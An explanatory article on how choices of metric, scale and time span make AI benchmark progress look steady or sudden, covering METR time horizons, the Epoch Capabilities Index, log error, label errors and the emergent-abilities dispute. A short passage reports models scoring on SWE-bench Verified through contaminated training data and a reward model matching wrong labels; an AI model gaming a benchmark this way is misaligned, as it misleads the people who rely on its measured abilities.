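# How the choice of measure and time span makes AI progress look steady or sudden

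## What is measured when AI is said to improve

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence by testing AI systems and plotting their scores against their release dates. How fast progress looks on such a graph depends on the unit on the vertical axis and the years it covers, as well as on the systems themselves. Two graphs widely used in 2026 cover many of the same models but look very different.

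The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines the scores from many tests into a single number for each model. In its data as of 1 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores 162. The best scores since September 2024 lie close to a straight line that rises 14 points a year.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, plots each model's *time horizon* instead. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. GPT-4's time horizon was about three and a half minutes. METR updated the graph in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal,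 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Plotted in minutes, the curve stays near zero for years and then rises steeply.

Five models that both organisations measured make the contrast easy to check. The time horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| Model | Released | ECI | Time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
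| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 320 |

By February 2025 the index had made two thirds of its total rise in the table, while the time horizon had made less than a fifth. Over the next nine months the index rose about a third faster per month than before, and the time horizon, measured in minutes, rose twelve times as fast as before. Both graphs are correct, and most of the difference between them disappears if one counts doublings instead of minutes. The time horizon doubled about four times in the first 23 months and about 2.4 times in the next nine, which is roughly one and a half times as fast.

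### Benchmarks, gains and records

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. It is an imperfect measure of some wider ability. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. METR warns that a two-hour time horizon does not mean a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. Results from late 2026 support this warning. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the group sets for employees. METR's November update had a similar result. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot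 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Most benchmark scores are percentages, and there are two common ways to state a change in a percentage. A rise from 80% to 90% is a difference of ten *percentage points*. It is also a *relative gain* of 12.5%, because ten is 12.5% of the starting 80. A rise from 10% to 20% is also ten percentage points, but a relative gain of 100%. A headline that a model "improved by 10%" from a score of 80% could therefore mean that it now scores either 90% or 88%.

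Graphs of progress also leave out most models. They show a *record series*, the best result achieved up to each date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes a model in its main series only if it scored strictly higher than every earlier release. Anthropic's Claude 2 is left out because it came out four months after GPT-4 and scored about seven points lower on the index.

A series that tracks the best score so far can never fall, and it rises in steps. The best ECI score rose by 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4's release and by 3.5 points in the next four months. The series also depends on how companies release models, since a company that ships five small upgrades instead of one large one adds five data points to the graph. Epoch AI therefore repeated its analysis with a value for every day, filled in between releases, so that more frequent releases would not be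 mistaken for faster progress. The record holder can also differ between measures. At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon METR had measured, but its ECI score was three points lower than that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released six days before Opus 4.5.

Benchmarks eventually *saturate*, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that the same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale, where a bad model and a terrible one both score zero. A benchmark separates models only while their scores are in the middle of the range, and models now pass through the middle quickly.

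The time horizon has no maximum in principle, but the tasks used to measure it have a limited length. Of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 set, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. By May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks.

### Straight lines, exponentials and S-curves

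*Linear* growth adds the same amount in each period, as in 10, 20, 30. *Exponential* growth multiplies by the same factor in each period, as in 10, 20, 40. Its doubling time is constant, which is why METR reports doubling times, whereas Epoch AI reports points per year. *S-shaped* growth starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again as it nears a ceiling. A score that rises from 10% to 20%, 80% and then 90% in successive years follows that shape.

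Any score with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100% tends to follow an S-shaped curve, even when the underlying ability grows at a constant rate. A standard formula for the curve gives the expected score as 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where *x* is how far the model's ability exceeds the difficulty of the benchmark. If *x* rises in equal steps of two from −4 to 4, the scores are about 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The first three scores alone would suggest that progress was accelerating, and the last two that it had nearly stopped. As a percentage of the previous score, however, the gain shrinks at every step, from 500% to 11%. Epoch AI adds that the curve is steeper for some benchmarks than others, and that the steep ones saturate soonest because a small increase in ability produces a large increase in score.

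The early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential. After 10, 20 and 40, the next value could be 80, or it could be 55 with a ceiling at 60. METR doesn't fit an S-curve to time horizons for this reason. With data from only the early part, small differences lead to very different estimates of the ceiling, and METR has seen no sign of a slowdown that would locate it. Its 2025 paper did compare an exponential with a straight line and with a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the exponential fitted much better than either. That supports the exponential as a description of the years measured so far, but it is weak evidence of how long the growth will last.

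### Acceleration, trend break and discontinuity

People who say that AI progress "has sped up" may mean any of three patterns. In an *acceleration*, each period's gain is larger than the one before. In a *trend break*, the rate of progress changes at a particular date and stays changed. In a *discontinuity*, the level jumps above the earlier trend, and the rate afterwards may be the same as before. The invented scores below all start at 50 and gain ten points in the first year.

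| Pattern | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Acceleration | 50 | 60 | 75 | 95 | 120 |
| Trend break | 50 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| Discontinuity | 50 | 60 | 90 | 100 | 110 |

In year 3, the trend break and the discontinuity have the same score, and the acceleration is five points lower. Someone with only the starting score and the year 3 score could not tell which had happened. Telling them apart requires results from several dates on both sides of the change, and measurement error in real results makes this harder.

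Real records also mix the patterns. The index seems to have had both a leap and a trend break in September 2024, when the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, came out. Epoch AI fits one line to the record-setting models without this feature and another to those with it. On that release date, the older line was at about 132.6 and the new one began at 137.3. This leap of nearly five points equals about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. The slope also rose, from 6 points a year to 14.

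A gradual acceleration is also possible. Epoch AI tried eight kinds of curve on several measures, and a pair of straight lines predicted later results best overall, but on any single measure some smoothly bending curves did well too.

Whether a record accelerates depends on its unit. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by more minutes each year than the year before, so it is always accelerating in minutes, even when the trend has not changed. A change in the trend would show up as a change in the doubling time. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI reported two changes of this kind, with dates and sizes that others can check: growth in the best ECI score became 90% faster in April 2024, and growth in the time horizon became 40% faster in October 2024.

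### Forecasts and warning time

The difference between these patterns matters most to people who have to plan. Suppose an important ability arrives when the invented score reaches 200. That takes 15 years with steady progress, 13 with the discontinuity, eight with the trend break, and between six and seven with the acceleration. A leap that doesn't change the rate makes every later milestone arrive earlier by the same amount, whereas a lasting change in the rate shifts distant milestones more than near ones.

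A forecast for 2026 went wrong in this way. In January, when the best model could manage tasks of about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon METR would have measured by December. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because recent growth might have been faster, Cotra raised the central guess to 24, with an 80th percentile of about 40. Within weeks METR put a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. The estimate for that model was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours.

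METR's January release gives doubling times of 196 days for the whole record since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, those rates lead to time horizons of roughly 22, 45 and 120 hours at the end of 2026, so forecasts could differ widely. If the working week that Faisal reported in November means 40 hours, the middle figure was nearest and Cotra's 80th-percentile forecast came true a month early. By then, however, METR was using a longer set of tasks.

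The other concern is how much warning the data would give. Some researchers expect that AI systems able to do AI research would speed up their own improvement, and they want to detect this early. Ho and colleagues used simulated scores to test how soon their method would detect a doubling in the rate of progress. It did so reliably within two to three months, but the simulation was a favourable case, with a single clean break and plenty of results on either side of it. They note that a real speed-up might be more gradual and require other methods. A discontinuity gives even less warning, because earlier scores need not change before the jump.

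### Progress over time and progress with computing power

Many graphs of AI progress plot scores against *training compute*, the amount of calculation used to train each model, rather than against dates. Both kinds of graph slope up to the right, so they are easy to confuse.

Suppose a score rises by ten points whenever training compute grows tenfold. If developers take two years over each tenfold increase, the score rises five points a year. If they then spend more and achieve a tenfold increase every year, it rises ten points a year, and a graph of score against date suddenly becomes steeper. A graph of score against compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, remains the same straight line, because the extra spending did not change how much the score rises with each tenfold increase.

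Better methods let developers reach the same score with less computation. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. A capability that needs 36 units of compute one year would then need six the next year and one the year after. A graph of scores against dates combines this reduction with the growth in training compute, so the researchers needed figures for each model's training compute to separate the two effects.

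Training compute does not include the computation a model uses while answering, which is substantial for reasoning models. Epoch AI lists this extra computation as one of several changes that arrived within the same few months of 2024. Another was heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for success. Because the changes came so close together, the date of the trend break alone is not enough to identify which of them caused it.

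## Percentage gains, error rates and logarithmic scales

Suppose the best AI system answers 50% of a benchmark's questions correctly one year, and 75%, 87.5% and 93.75% in the next three years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 93.75% |
| Percentage points gained | – | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| Relative gain in accuracy | – | 50% | 17% | 7% |
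| Error rate | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| Log error (base 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Questions per error | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Progress is slowing when measured by accuracy. The gain halves each year, and the relative gain shrinks even faster because the starting score keeps rising.

The *error rate*, the share of questions the system gets wrong, halves every year. *Log error* is minus the logarithm of the error rate, and it turns this steady halving into a straight line. In base 2, log error is the number of halvings from 100% to the current error rate. In base 10, it counts the nines in the accuracy, so 90% scores 1, 99% scores 2 and 99.9% scores 3. The base changes the numbers on the axis but not the shape of the curve.

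The number of questions per error (one divided by the error rate) doubles every year, so it grows exponentially. "Slowing", "steady" and "exponential" are all accurate descriptions of these four results. A fifth year at 96.875% would continue all three patterns, so more data of the same kind would not show which description is best.

Log error also distorts progress, because it spreads out scores near 100% and squeezes together scores near zero. Going from 98% to 99% adds a full unit, while going from 1% to 2% adds about 0.015. In log error, the S-shaped series from the previous section (2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%) rises by about 0.16, 0.8, 2.1 and 2.7, which looks like a rapid acceleration even though the underlying ability grew steadily. The logarithm of the odds (right answers divided by wrong ones) stretches both ends of the scale equally and would show that series as a straight line.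 On the log-odds scale, the series in the table would slow slightly, with steps of 1.6, 1.2 and 1.1.

### Image recognition in 2017

In 2017 the writer Sarah Constantin reviewed how much AI had improved since the rise of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. For images, the main evidence was ImageNet, an annual contest that began in 2010. Programs labelled photographs, and a program was correct if any of its five guesses matched the recorded label. Accuracy had jumped in 2012 and then begun to level off, so she wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing down.

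Readers pointed out that accuracy has to flatten as it nears 100%, however fast the errors disappear. Constantin agreed, added a correction and replotted the results as log error. On that scale, the ImageNet record rose roughly in a straight line from 2010 to 2016, apart from the jump in 2012.

A few published results are enough to reproduce the reversal. The best error rate in 2010 was 28.2%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives 16.4% for the 2012 winner, a neural network called AlexNet. In early 2015, a paper on batch normalisation, a training technique, reported 4.82%. The error rate fell by 11.8 points in the first two years and by 11.6 points in roughly the next two and a half. Progress therefore slowed by about a fifth when measured in points per year, but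 its rate nearly doubled when measured in halvings per year.

Log error fell in a straight line while computing power grew exponentially, which suggested that each doubling of computing power cut errors by about the same proportion. Constantin therefore concluded that adding more computing power should keep reducing errors, whereas the first post had described the returns as flattening out.

The same relationship also supports a more pessimistic summary. Suppose that computing power in the worked series doubles every year, from one unit to two, four and eight. The first improvement takes one extra unit and adds 25 points, while the last takes four extra units and adds 6.25, so each extra unit adds a sixteenth as many points as it did at the start. The points gained per unit fall steeply even though each doubling of computing power cuts the error rate by the same proportion.

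### Handwritten digits

Constantin also replotted six other image benchmarks. All rose on the new scale except possibly MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. The records below come from *The MNIST Database* by LeCun, Cortes and Burges.

| Year | Error rate | Images wrong | Log error (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.70% | 70 | 7.16 |
| 2002 | 0.56% | 56 | 7.48 |
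| 2003 | 0.40% | 40 | 7.97 |
| 2006 | 0.39% | 39 | 8.00 |
| 2010 | 0.35% | 35 | 8.16 |
| 2011 | 0.27% | 27 | 8.53 |
| 2012 | 0.23% | 23 | 8.76 |

The first post said MNIST was "clearly" levelling off because the error rate took five years to halve and then 20 years to halve again. The 20 years are counted from 1998, so the second halving took at most about 14 years. The argument already compared halvings, which are equal steps on a log scale, so switching to log error could not overturn it.

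Progress on MNIST still levels off on the new scale. The error rate fell by a factor of about 1.75 in the five years from 1998 to 2003, then took nine years, until 2012, to fall by almost the same factor again. The latest record in Constantin's post, 0.21%, was barely lower than the 2012 rate.

However, most of the slowdown came between 2003 and 2010, when the lowest number of misclassified images fell by only five. Ciresan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *Convolutional Neural Network Committees for Handwritten Character Classification*, describe "many years of stagnation" before the error rate fell to 0.35%. They then reached 0.27% by combining seven neural networks, and a committee of 35 networks reached 0.23% the next year. Accuracy rose by 0.06 percentage points a year both from 1998 to 2003 and from 2010 to 2012, but the logarithm of the error rate fell almost twice as fast in the later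 period.

Log error also magnifies small differences when accuracy is close to 100%. Deng (2012), in *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digit Images for Machine Learning Research*, notes that an error rate of 0.27% means 27 wrong answers. With a fresh sample of 10,000 digits, chance would typically move that count by about five, more than the gap between the 2011 and 2012 records. Five images change accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, but at this error rate they change log error by at least a quarter of a unit.

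### What a change of scale preserves

Any series that keeps rising will form a straight line on some scale. For example, replacing each score with the date on which a system first reached it always produces a straight line. Straightness alone is therefore weak evidence that progress was steady or that the scale is the right one. The evidence is stronger if researchers choose the scale in advance, for independent reasons, and the same scale straightens several records. Constantin's benchmarks offer some evidence of this stronger kind, though MNIST is probably an exception.

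Researchers' working habits can also make progress on a benchmark look smoother. In *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, Greenblatt argues that researchers often stop tuning a system once it beats the previous best. Batch normalisation was a relatively large advance, but the paper that introduced it reported an ImageNet error rate of 4.82%, only slightly below the previous best of 4.94%.

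Economists have met the same problem with school tests. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, studied how the reading gap between Black and white American children changed from kindergarten to third grade. They rescaled the scores in plausible ways that kept every child in the same order. This reversed the growth of the gap in one survey and made that growth much smaller in another. In an earlier version of the paper, Bond and Lang explain that test scores are *ordinal*, meaning they rank people without fixing the distances between them, so any rescaling that keeps the order is potentially valid.

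Any such rescaling preserves the order of scores, the periods when a record did not change, and the date on which systems first passed a given score. MNIST's near-standstill from 2003 to 2006 is therefore visible on every smooth scale anyone would plausibly use, although one could design a scale that makes the difference of a single image look arbitrarily large.

A true jump survives too, provided the rescaling is continuous. If ability leaps from one level to another without passing through the levels between, no continuous stretching of the axis can close the gap. But the size of the jump compared with the steps around it does depend on the scale. Take scores of 50%, 60%, 90% and 95%:

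| Scale | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, in points | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| Log error (base 2) | 0.32 | 2 | 1 |
| Questions per error | 0.5 | 7.5 | 10 |

The second step is six times as large as the third in accuracy and twice as large in log error, but smaller in questions per error. AI Impacts similarly put the 2012 ImageNet jump at three, four or six years of earlier progress, depending on the scale.

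Smooth rescaling, such as switching to a logarithmic scale, preserves the ratio between the rates of progress just before and just after a sudden change. If a score rises by two points a month just before the break and four points a month just after it, rescaling multiplies both rates by the same factor, so progress still doubles in speed. Further from the break, the factor varies and the ratio between the two rates can change. Benchmark records are usually too sparse to measure the rates right at the break.

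### Choosing a scale for a purpose

Measuring how much faster or slower progress has become requires an *interval scale*, on which a unit means the same difference everywhere, as with degrees Celsius. The 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI has no such scale for general capability. A scale can still suit a particular use.

Raw accuracy is the natural measure when every item counts equally. For example, an office might process 1,600 forms a day and pay the same amount to correct each mistake. As accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, 87.5% and 93.75%, daily mistakes fall from 800 to 400, 200 and 100. The first improvement saves 400 corrections a day and the last saves only 100, so the shrinking gains in accuracy reflect shrinking benefits.

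This argument requires the benchmark's questions to resemble the work. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026) uses FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems, to show what can go wrong. A gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems. It could reflect a broad improvement in mathematics, or a single new skill that solves 60 similar problems. The designer's choice of questions determines how much each skill counts toward the score.

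Log error is a better measure when each halving of the error rate is worth as much as the last. That could be true if different uses tolerate very different error rates. Suppose one customer will accept at most one failure in 10 attempts, another one in 20, and a third one in 40. Starting from one failure in 10, each halving of the error rate wins one more customer.

Another argument for measuring error on a log scale is that it better reflects the effort needed to improve. AI Impacts expects that cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, although both remove one percentage point. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "every single nine is the same amount of work". He roughly estimated that five years at Tesla had brought two or three nines. This is one engineer's rule of thumb, and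 equal effort does not imply equal benefit. If every failure does the same harm, adding the second nine of reliability (90% to 99%) prevents ten times as much harm as adding the third (99% to 99.9%).

The number of questions per error is useful when it matters how long a system can run without failing. In other cases, the first few successes may matter most. If a system finds a valid proof in one attempt out of 100 and a computer can easily check the results, its users can run it many times. Raising its success rate from 1% to 2% halves the expected number of attempts, whereas going from 98% to 99% makes almost no difference. The relative gain in accuracy reflects this better than log error does.

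### Wrong answers in the answer key

Using log error means assuming that a perfect system would score 100%. But many benchmarks contain *label errors*, questions whose recorded answer is wrong, so a system that always gave the true answer would score below 100%.

Suppose 5% of the labels in the worked series are wrong, and the system's error rate on the other questions still halves every year. If the system never matches a wrong label, its measured error rates in successive years are 52.5%, 28.8%, 16.9% and 10.9%. The base-2 logarithm of the error rate falls by 0.87, then 0.77, then 0.63, so progress appears to slow even on a logarithmic scale, where it had looked steady.

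If the ceiling is known, researchers can correct for it. For WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, Epoch AI subtracts the score a system could get by guessing, then divides by the difference between the ceiling and that guessing score. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%, with a ceiling of 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes (60 − 25)/(95 − 25), or 50%.

Wrong labels in test sets make it harder to find the highest score a program can reach. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used datasets and had five crowd workers review each label they checked. They counted a label as wrong when fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The estimate for ImageNet was about 6%, but it rose to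 nearly 20% when experts also examined images the algorithm had not flagged. Many of the additional cases were pictures with more than one valid label, which matter less when a program has five guesses.

Northcutt and colleagues confirmed only 15 wrong labels out of 10,000 in MNIST, but the record-setting system of 2012 made only 23 errors in total. If all 15 counted against every system, the remaining errors fell from 55 to 25 between 1998 and 2003, and from 25 to 8 by 2012. Errors then halved 0.23 times a year in the first period and 0.18 times a year in the second. Without the correction, the rates are 0.16 and 0.09. Correcting for the 15 labels therefore removes more than half of the relative slowdown between the two periods.

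That calculation may overcorrect, because systems can learn to reproduce the mistakes in a dataset. Among 34 ImageNet models tested on a set of mislabelled images, the large network NASNet ranked first at matching the original labels but 29th at matching the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. On the full test set, correcting the labels left the rankings largely unchanged.

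Language benchmarks have the same problems. The *Technical Performance* chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports error rates of up to 42% on widely used evaluations. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) found that new benchmarks often inherit mistakes from the older ones they draw on. One leading reward model, a system that scores other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels Land detected, compared with 38% for similar models. Land considers this consistent with training on the test data or adapting too closely to the benchmark.

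Label errors can also hide real failures. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers tend to retire a benchmark once scores reach 90–95% and blame the remaining errors on bad labels. The team gave questions from 15 older benchmarks to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which leading models scored about 95%, they removed 26 of 300 sampled questions as badly written. For most of the benchmarks, label problems explained more than half of the models' failures. Yet on most of the cleaned benchmarks no model scored 100%. Several leading models of the time failed a question that described someone stirring coffee with a pen and asked whether the pen or the coffee ended up full of ink.

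The share of remaining errors that a gain removes depends on the highest achievable score. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. If none of those were solvable, the highest achievable score would be about 83.6%, and the six-month gain would have removed more than two thirds of the remaining errors, compared with about a quarter if 100% were achievable.

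The lower ceiling was also uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one case the tests required a setting that the problem description never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from a later release of the software. OpenAI found that the training data of every leading model it tested included some of the problems or solutions, and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

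## How pass-or-fail scoring makes gradual improvement look sudden

Many benchmarks give no credit for partly right answers. A sum with one wrong digit scores zero, and so does a program that fails one of its ten checks. Suppose an answer has L parts, and a model gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p^L. With ten parts, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the chance of a fully right answer from about 0.1% to 3%, and raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 raises it from 3% to 35%.

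| Chance of getting each part right | Average parts right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Raising accuracy on each part by one percentage point adds about 0.02 points to the score for whole answers near the top of the table and about nine points near the bottom. The rise comes later when answers have more parts. A model gets half of all ten-part answers right when p reaches 93%, but with 100 parts it needs 99.3%.

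The formula is smooth, so a smooth rise in p cannot produce a true jump in the score. Real graphs look more abrupt than the formula because tests have few questions and the graphs include few models. On a 100-question test, a model with a true success rate of 0.6% scores zero more than half the time. If one model has a p of 70% and the next has 95%, the score goes from 3% to 60% and the graph has no points in between.

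The distortion also depends on how independent the errors in different parts of an answer are. If a model gets either every part right or every part wrong, its score for whole answers is p, the same as its accuracy on each part, so pass-or-fail scoring causes no distortion.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and other researchers described tasks on which small models did no better than guessing, but models above a certain size did much better. They called these abilities *emergent* and showed eight examples from five families of models. One well-known case was three-digit addition. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-3 suddenly became able to do it at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and Google's LaMDA at 68 billion.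 The finding worried safety researchers because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had produced most of these jumps. In their account, the chance p of getting each *token* right (a token is a short piece of text, such as a digit or part of a word) rises smoothly with model size. The chance of getting all L tokens of a long answer right is roughly p^L, which stays near zero until p is high and then rises steeply.

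They first tested this on four GPT-3 models, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Scored on exact answers, the models seemed to acquire the skill suddenly. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by *edit distance*, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, the improvement looked smooth. They also generated enough extra test questions to show that even the smallest model scored above chance on exact answers, and that accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts.

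They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Two metrics accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives one point if the model rates the correct option as most likely and zero otherwise. BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, and the jumps rarely appeared under the other metrics, which suggests that the high share isn't just because most tasks use these two. LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the probabilities a model assigns and the correct answer.

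Finally, the researchers produced apparent jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. As the networks grew, their error in reconstructing images fell smoothly. But when the researchers counted only the images with an error below a fixed cut-off, the ability seemed to arrive suddenly. Requiring a network to classify several images correctly in a row had the same effect.

All these graphs have model size on the horizontal axis, whereas most claims about the speed of AI progress concern time. The two largest GPT-3 models in the test had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold difference, but a developer can release a small and a large model on the same day. The same arithmetic would apply if p rose from year to year, but these experiments did not test that.

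### Users who need the whole answer

Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often want exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and giving partial credit for 37 is of little use. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares exact-answer scoring to a one-metre hurdle. As an athlete trains, the height of their jump increases gradually, but their chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once that height is close to a metre.

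The right measure therefore depends on what happens to a partly correct answer. The office in the previous section pays to correct each mistake, so every correct part saves it money. But suppose another office sends out ten-field forms unchecked, and one wrong field makes a form invalid. As p rises from 80% to 90% and then 95%, the share of valid forms climbs from 11% to 35% and then 60%. This office has almost no use for the model until it is nearly perfect, so there is a real threshold in the model's usefulness to it.

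### Jumps that remain on smooth measures

Wei also pointed to tasks where partial credit did not remove the jump, such as transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet. Even the curve for the *loss*, which falls as a model gives more probability to the correct text, bent sharply at a certain model size.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mix of text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. On eight, scores improved from the start as the training loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and school mathematics in English and Chinese, models stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the two sets of exam questions, the researchers also plotted the probability the models gave to the correct answer, and the threshold remained.

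After the threshold, scores climbed gradually. Changing the metric here therefore leaves a break in the trend but no jump in scores. The threshold also does not hold for every model. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two versions of one model that researchers trained further on Basque. The two predicted Basque text equally well, but the version whose training included some English gained eight points on Basque tasks between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never made a similar gain.

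Du and colleagues also found a weakness in the Brier score. On a four-option question, a model that is always certain of a randomly chosen option has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better). If it learns to give every option 25%, its score improves to 0.75, although it still does no better than chance at picking the right answer. The Brier score can therefore improve smoothly because a model becomes less overconfident, so the LaMDA result is weaker evidence that the ability itself grew smoothly.

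Chance in training may also explain jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each of several sizes, changing only the *random seed*, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit ones. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that largely succeeded and one that largely failed. The groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure based on loss.

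As the models got larger, the share of training runs that succeeded mostly rose gradually. Published graphs usually show only one model per size, so they can show a jump when one model happens to fail and the next happens to succeed. In a similar counting task, one random seed produced an almost straight line across model sizes and another produced a sudden jump. Such jumps are real differences between models, but the size at which they appear is partly due to chance. The evidence comes from small models and partly retrained ones, because training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much.

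A jump can also occur within a single training run. For *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied saved versions of small language models, with ten random seeds at each of five sizes. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two versions saved 1,000 steps apart in a 143,000-step run. The jump coincided with a change in *attention patterns*, which determine the earlier tokens a model draws on. When the researchers copied the new patterns into the version from just before the jump, they recovered most of the improvement.

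This is strong evidence of a sudden internal change, since probability is a smooth measure and the intervention suggests a cause. But each test used a single example, and the timing varied across seeds. If a model learns thousands of such skills at different times, its average score on a broad benchmark can still rise smoothly.

### Whether a smooth measure gives warning

A smooth measure is more useful if it reveals a jump in advance. Wei noted that loss had improved in small models while their accuracy was still at chance, but that nobody had been able to use this to predict when accuracy would rise. Edit distance makes past results on addition look orderly, but a forecaster would have had to choose it beforehand and know how to convert it into a rate of exact answers. Windows on Theory adds that for many real tasks, nobody knows the right way to divide the work into parts until someone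 has solved the task.

Multiple-choice tests add a further difficulty because the score also depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options, which change too. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined this on a set of science questions. The log probability of the correct answer correlated strongly with training compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when they compared the correct answer with the other listed options, and fell again when they converted the result to right or wrong. If a model's probability for the correct answer rises from 5% to 10% while a wrong option goes from 4% to 12%, the model now gets the question wrong even though it has become better at predicting the correct text. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score did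 not solve this problem.

Gains that look sudden can sometimes be predicted. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By varying the amount of extra training, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability without the extra training.

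### Small gains per step and long tasks

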